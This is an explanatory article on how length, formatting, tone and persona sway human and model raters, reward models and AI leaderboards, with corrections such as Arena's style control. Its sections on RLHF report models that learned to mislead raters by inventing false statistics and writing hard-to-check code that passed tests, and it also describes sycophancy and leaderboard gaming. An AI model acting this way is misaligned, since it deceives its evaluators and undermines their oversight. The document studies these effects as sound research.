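# How style and persona affect the evaluation and training of AI models

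## What is the style of an answer, and how can it become a training signal?

Much of what developers know about the quality of AI chat models comes from comparisons, in which a person, or a language model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Websites use these picks to rank models, and developers train on them. Raters respond to an answer's style as well as its content, so training can teach a model the style they prefer. Length is the best-known example, but raters can also favor headings, a cheerful tone or confident wording.

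Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One answer is a single line: about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level. The other opens with praise for the question, explains air pressure and high-altitude cooking under separate headings, and gives the wrong temperature, 85 °C, in bold. A rater who knows the physics or looks it up will pick the short answer, but a rater in a hurry may well pick the long one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that longer answers can feel more thorough and even more trustworthy to people who judge quickly.

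Style is how an answer is presented: its length, formatting, tone, word choice and apparent confidence. Substance is what the answer claims or does, including whether it is correct, complete and useful. In the Everest pair, the headings and the compliment are style, and the wrong temperature is substance.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a similar contrast between two imaginary models. (Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.) Model A is factual and good at code but terse, while Model B is weaker on correctness and writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. They decline to name an overall winner, since A is better on substance and B on style. For their analysis, they measured style by counting tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and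 lists. These counts are easy to take but don't measure tone or confidence.

Lambert also prints real replies from two versions of Tülu 3, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version without preference training answered in four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with it gave a numbered list with bold labels, then a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert finds the information in the two replies similar. The second reply was longer, although the developers had used a variant of preference training that controls for length. Lambert chose this single pair as an illustration, so it does not show how common the change is.

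### Personas

A persona is a character or manner that someone gives to a model, such as "nerdy", "warm" or "expert physician". The easiest way to give a model a persona is to ask for it. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks a model to write an email about the past month's work while "acting as a burnt out employee". The request doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model behaves as usual for the next user.

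Developers can also train a persona into a model's weights, a practice they call character training. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on those traits, described the procedure in a podcast interview that Lambert quotes. She wrote descriptions of the traits, and the model then made up user questions relevant to a trait, generated answers, and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. This produced ranked answers, the same kind of data that human raters supply, without using human judgments of the answers.

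There was almost no academic work on character training until Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published an open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three freely downloadable models on eleven personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They report that training shaped the persona more effectively than a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) or activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it writes). As of mid-2026, Lambert thinks the trade-offs of character training are still unknown.

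Some personas change only the style of an answer. When several personality-trained versions of one small Llama model were asked where to buy steroids, all of them refused, each in its own voice. But a malevolent persona changes more than voice, and Maiya and colleagues observe that an assistant's character affects its apparent values and beliefs as well as its surface behaviour. Lambert's definition of character training has broadened too. An earlier draft of his RLHF Book chapter, *Product, UX, and Model Character*, described it as shaping the manner of a response "rather than the content", while the current chapter lists personality, values and manner together.

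### Where style and substance overlap

Expressed confidence is the most awkward case because it is part of both an answer's style and its content. "It boils at 70 °C" and "I think it's around 70 °C, but check" differ in tone, but they also give the reader different information about how far to rely on the figure. Removing the hedge from a shaky claim therefore changes the claim itself.

Layout can also make an answer more useful, as when a numbered list helps someone follow a recipe at the stove. Some requests call for a particular tone. Lambert reprints a rubric, a checklist for grading answers, for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts and conveying "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The right amount of a style feature also varies with the task. In *Preference Learning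 for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of conciseness, where the best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing.

A polite tone can hide a factual error. Suppose a user is convinced that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and the model politely but wrongly agrees. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A rater who marks the reply down for sycophancy is judging its substance rather than its tone, because the model could have corrected the user just as politely.

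These overlaps matter when measuring style bias, which is a difference in a verdict caused by style while substance stays fixed. An experimenter who shortens an answer by deleting its hedges also changes its substance.

### From a verdict to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main method for training models on verdicts about their answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank model answers. It first trained its GPT-3 model to imitate the sample answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which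 one was preferred. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In the last stage, which involved no human labelling, the chat model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

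The verdicts measured preference only roughly. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. They mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects verdicts to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

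P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(winner beats loser), which is 0.31 if the winner scores a point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores a point lower.

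The label on a pair doesn't record why a rater chose one answer over the other. If hurried raters choose the long Everest answer 60% of the time, its best-fitting score is 0.405 points higher than the other answer's, whether the raters liked the headings, the compliment or the extra explanation. Reward models do learn such preferences in practice.

Optimization can then enlarge a small lead. RLHF usually balances the score against a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.405, which corresponds to a 60–40 split among raters, multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end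 up giving the long, wrong one 98% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because real training runs stop short of the ideal solution and β varies. But the spread of the scores matters as well as their order, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can train different chat models.

People now judge only some of the answers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Language models acting as judges do most of the scoring in model evaluation and also produce training data. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and some written principles, then selects the answer that fits the principles better. More recently, developers have had judges grade answers against rubrics and used the grades directly as rewards, mostly for tasks that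 have no checkable solution. Where a program can run the code or verify the sum, developers can reward correctness without a judge. Developers still use human labels for hard cases and to establish ground truth, and the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels are consistent but heavily biased. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias doesn't. The rule seems to understate human bias about style, since Lambert himself attributes the wordiness of RLHF models to the average tastes of human labelers.

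### Spurious features and the limits of preference data

A reward model's preference for length is an error only if length adds nothing to the quality of the answer. Lamparth and colleagues test for this conditionally. An answer has features such as correctness, completeness, length and number of exclamation marks. A feature is spurious if changing it, while the prompt and all other features stay fixed, does not change the answer's expected true quality. In symbols, with R for true quality, E[R | prompt, all features] does not change with a spurious feature i.

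Headings could correlate with quality in raw data, for example because careful writers often use them, and still be spurious by this test. Once a reader knows that an answer is correct, complete and easy to follow, the headings may add no information about its quality.

Length is harder to classify. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and it may also contain more hedging, which is itself informative. Lamparth and colleagues call such features partially informative, and length tends to qualify as relevant under their definition for that reason. The result also depends on which features are listed. If completeness is left out, length will look important. The test also requires answers that differ in only one feature, which isn't always possible because one feature can limit another, as when a three-word reply leaves little room for exclamation marks.

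*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead defines spurious factors causally, as factors that have no causal influence on the true reward but can still influence the learned one. Its examples are length and stylistic bias. The causal and conditional definitions agree only under extra assumptions, including that no hidden cause affects both the features and the quality.

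Either way, the test requires knowing each answer's true quality, but preference data record only which answer people preferred. Some of the missing information doesn't matter, such as the absolute level of the scores. Preferences can't determine that level, because adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. OpenAI therefore shifted the InstructGPT scores so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero.

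Correlated features cause more trouble. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, because complete answers usually need some elaboration. If raters keep choosing long, complete answers over short, incomplete ones, a reward for completeness and a reward for length predict the votes equally well. Unless length and completeness are perfectly correlated, enough votes could in principle separate the two rewards, but when the correlation is strong this takes a great deal of data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "reward confusion" for the failure in which limited data leave the true reward indistinguishable from a wrong one.

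Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers with ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated votes from a known rule that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%. Then they trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on samples with different correlations between the two ratings, and tested each model on new pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

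| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tests a reward model only on data like its training data would see almost nothing wrong. The real correlation between the two ratings in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. The experiment doesn't estimate any style bias, because both features concern substance and the votes are artificial. But the same statistical problem would arise with length and completeness.

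When raters write their own prompts, as Arena's voters do, their preferences can also be hard to separate from the kinds of prompts they write. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their votes may learn to favour jargon in answers to such questions, whoever asks them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a version of this with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, each writing its own type of prompt. When each aim always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all three reward models they tested had just below 55% accuracy on pairs that combined one group's aim with the other's type of prompt, even though each model received the rater's aim as an input.

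Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their work on Arena votes. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so researchers who analyze existing votes may attribute the effect of better quality to style. Li and colleagues want randomized trials, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise ask for data in which researchers deliberately vary the features. For the Everest question, researchers would write four answers (short and right, short and wrong, long and right, long and wrong) and randomly assign pairs of them to raters.

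## How much do length, formatting and tone sway human raters?

Some evidence about human raters comes from experiments in which researchers vary an answer's style and try to keep its content fixed. Other evidence comes from votes on public sites, which are far more numerous, but style and quality can vary together in the answers people vote on.

### Experiments on length and wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to holding content fixed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published (UC Irvine, 2025). They showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models wrote nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of stated certainty ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") with three lengths. The barest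 versions were about 9 words long and gave only the answer and the certainty phrase. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. Each of the 179 participants saw one version for each of 40 questions.

Participants trusted answers with short explanations more than bare answers, and answers with long explanations most. But the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read long explanations rated the correct one higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read bare answers. Guessing would give 50%, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no real difference between 54% and 57%. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so length was not purely a matter of style here.

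Stated certainty also had a strong effect on participants' confidence in an answer, which rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, but participants couldn't have known that. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' default explanations.

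More recent work suggests that length is far from the only thing raters consider. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers generated to differ in quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Human judges preferred the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so they can't simply have been picking the longer one. The researchers then generated new versions with the lengths reversed and had the same people judge again. However, writing to a word limit can change an answer's content as well as its length, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis doesn't separate length bias from substantive quality.

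Experimental evidence on formatting alone is thin. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) over plain prose in 57% of 60 verdicts. With so few verdicts, that result is consistent with no preference.

There is better evidence that assertive wording hides errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five chat models hidden instructions to write like an authority on the topic, like someone unfamiliar with it, in complex language, or in simple language. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers, whom the researchers hired online and paid per task, then marked the errors without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rates. These are the shares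 of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found slightly more errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported only half as many. The crowdworkers reported more errors than usual in cautious answers, which actually contained fewer. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors they reported.

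The instructions did change the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so Hosking and colleagues' own count is needed for comparison. It covers only about 60 answers per instruction, if they spread the 300 evenly, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Factual errors also had little effect on how much people liked an answer. In another part of the work, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

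### Models that gained approval without gaining accuracy

Other experimenters changed the whole model and compared people's approval with its accuracy. In an early example, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). On 255 prompts, 71 crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

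The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 classified as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger imitation model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

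Gudibande and colleagues concluded that confident, well-structured answers had won over raters who lacked the expertise or time to catch the errors. Their evidence is indirect, because the crowdworkers rated different prompts from those in the accuracy tests. The scores therefore don't show that the crowdworkers approved of particular wrong answers. The imitation models had also become much better at following instructions, which is a real improvement.

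*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness on the same answers. It tested small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

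They ran the reading task with two different reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming they lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, but approval did:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
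|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

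Style explains only part of this. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, whereas before it had sometimes begun by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. But it also invented more convincing evidence, including false statistics, which is a matter of substance. The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case a wrong program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

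### What votes show about tone and length

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, examined tone in Arena votes. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, ignoring the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the topic itself. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, "neutral" calm and factual, "negative" slightly dismissive or critical, and "very negative" angry or sarcastic. The table gives the percentage of contests each row's tone won against each column's.

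| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that users may find neutral answers disengaged, especially on creative or open-ended tasks. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, which they link to requests such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that plays along beats one that deflects. If so, very negative answers won partly because they did what the user asked. If the classifier labelled curt refusals as negative, that could also explain why some negative answers lost, since Hosking's raters disliked refusals more than any other fault.

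Some cells may also be based on few votes. For example, the published win rate for very negative answers against positive ones is 0.402597, which is what 31 wins in 77 contests would give.

Cheerful answers also tend to differ from neutral ones in length and formatting. When Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model with only tone and emoji counts, very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.042. Adding length and formatting reduced it to 0.029, so about a third of the apparent effect of cheerfulness overlapped with those features. The coefficient for emoji count was close to zero in both versions.

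Longer answers won much more often than shorter ones on a voting platform run by the data company Scale AI. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two anonymous answers during an ordinary conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad.

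Scale AI's users also favored heavier Markdown formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people associate a wait with more careful thinking. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's voting site, raises the opposite possibility, that slow responses put users off regardless of content. Scale AI's users watch both answers arrive in real time, while the French site shows them together once both are ready.

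These preferences were large enough to affect Scale AI's rankings. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from first place to fourth. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh.

Li and colleagues noted that a style may win Arena votes only because it goes with better answers, and Chen and colleagues and Scale AI both acknowledge the same limit. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French site, partly addresses this by separating patterns among one model's answers from differences between models, though a single model's longer answers may still be its better ones. It also measured formatting, length and language features such as readability, and found that many of their associations with votes overlap, so it is hard to credit a win to any one of them.

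Like any preference label, a vote doesn't record whether the chosen answer was correct. A vote for the friendlier of two accurate replies therefore looks the same as a vote for a friendly wrong answer over a dry correct one. The vote also doesn't show whether the voter read both answers to the end.

### Do expertise, time and fact-checking help?

Expertise helps people spot errors but doesn't necessarily make them less fond of long answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers and experts compared answers that differed in accuracy and length. When the crowdworkers judged accuracy, short, correct answers earned an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head results) of 963, and short answers with several major factual errors earned 955. That gap implies that the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. The experts were better at catching the errors, though they still missed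 some. But when judging helpfulness, they preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did. This could be a bias, or the experts may have seen more value in the extra detail.

Scale AI's voters still favored length and formatting, although about 89% had at least some college education. However, general education does not guarantee knowledge of the topic, and most of their prompts were conversational rather than technical.

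Steyvers's participants mostly lacked such knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. For the trivia questions, the researchers told them not to look anything up. The results therefore describe people who can't check an answer and have to judge it by how it reads.

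Hosking and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to verify facts using Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers whether or not they found the errors, so they had little financial reason to search hard. The researchers suggest using trained annotators with better incentives.

Wen's raters had relevant experience, earned more for correct judgments and, in the programming task, could run the code, yet they approved more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF. But their time was limited. They had three minutes in the reading task, while the answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could find the right answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, so their results don't show how much longer a rater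 would need.

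## Can a leaderboard be corrected for style?

Voters reward length and formatting along with quality, so a ranking based on their votes does too. Arena tries to estimate how much these features affect votes and subtract that effect from each model's score, an adjustment it calls style control. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site before the site became a company, introduced the method in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*, the original edition of the post by Li and colleagues.

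### The regression behind style control

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to compute its ordinary scores, which rate whole AI models rather than single answers. The chance that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B), where β is a model's strength and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Arena estimates the strengths with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per model. The column is +1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The regression then fits the strengths to the votes, just as training fits a reward model's scores to preference pairs.

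Style control adds four columns to each row:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding feature, and is the same for every model. If a model wins partly because its answers are long, some of the credit moves from its β to γ₁. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values.

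Li and colleagues measure the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it gives 20/60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the one between the short answers. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, so both gaps would count the same in its rankings.

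If two models, A and B, are equally strong, the length coefficient is 0.25, and A's answer is one unit higher on the length feature, then A's chance of winning is σ(0.25), or 56%. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, this advantage equals a lead of about 43 points.

It is less clear how much longer an answer has to be to score one unit higher. The raw ratio reaches 1 only if the other answer is empty. Li and colleagues then "normalize" the ratio, but they don't explain how in their post. In such regressions, normalizing often means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented figure), an answer three times as long as its rival would score 1.67 units higher and win 60% of the time. With no rescaling, it would score 0.5 units higher and win 53% of the time. The published coefficients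 therefore show which features matter most, but not the effect of, say, doubling an answer's length.

Li and colleagues ran the regression with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists is fairly large when the regression leaves out length, but it shrinks by almost three quarters when length is included, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Chen and colleagues found a similar length coefficient, 0.238, when they repeated the analysis in April 2025 with tone and emoji as additional variables.

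### What changed in the rankings

These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024, before and after each correction. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
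| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the correction for style, the leader stayed first, but two small models that had ranked level with much larger ones fell well behind them. Li and colleagues began their post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly, and style was part of the answer. They also write in their summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in their figures it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

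Arena still uses the method in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* explains that style control works by adding extra features to the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend. The company has also published its ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can run the style-controlled version on the votes that Arena releases.

In October 2026, Arena's site still listed the original four features in its description of style control. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend their controls for tone and emoji to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry adding them to the standard rankings.

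In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. The wording of the entry implies that style control was already the default elsewhere.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to length or formatting, adding a term to the regression for each. It had begun turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into contests between two models, and the votes from these contests favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

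### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark that its developers corrected for length a few months before Arena introduced style control. A model answers 805 instructions, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

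A model could score much higher on the original version of AlpacaEval by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested each model with its usual prompt, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for detail.

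Their correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction term)

The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out as its input grows, so making an answer longer brings diminishing gains. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as 0.96. Each model has its own length coefficient φ, whereas Arena uses one coefficient for all models.

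After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been exactly as long as the baseline's. The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the prompt:

| Model | Original win rate, concise | Original win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
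|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

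The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value of 0.07 was above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval had favored length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the new scores measure substance alone, because Arena's ranking wasn't yet corrected for length.

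A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts all of a model's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression attributes those losses to length and discounts them. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. They then added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

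### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, a model that Meta had tuned to please voters tested Arena's style correction. Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. The launch announcement, reprinted in the blogger Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that this version was optimized for conversation and was not the one people could download.

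With style control on, the experimental version of Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggested that Meta had tuned it to give detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting. Chen and colleagues also named it, along with Grok-3, as a model known for strong stylistic and emotional appeal.

Arena responded on April 8 with a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to add the downloadable version to the site. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Arena was updating its own policies as a result.

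According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of variants and had optimized this one for chat. Heise also notes that Arena's rules did not explicitly ban customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't said that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

The downloadable version of Maverick entered the ranking at about 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

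Style control therefore removed only three of the roughly thirty places between the two versions. The comparison is rough, because the places aren't evenly spaced and the two ranks date from different days. Still, most of the experimental version's advantage came from something other than the four features Arena measured. Some of it may have come from a cheerful tone, which the standard correction leaves out, and some from better conversation.

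Voters continued to like the experimental version of Maverick. PyPI's *Arena-Rank* page includes a sample ranking based on Arena votes, without style control, that places it slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Private testing of variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in contests collected from Arena between January and March 2025. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. Arena let these companies test variants privately under code names and publish only the score of the one they released.

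Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unsurprising because each score had an error margin of about 20 points, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above their average by luck alone.

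Real variants also differ in quality and style, so the gain can be larger. Two versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't show that Meta had released the highest-scoring one.

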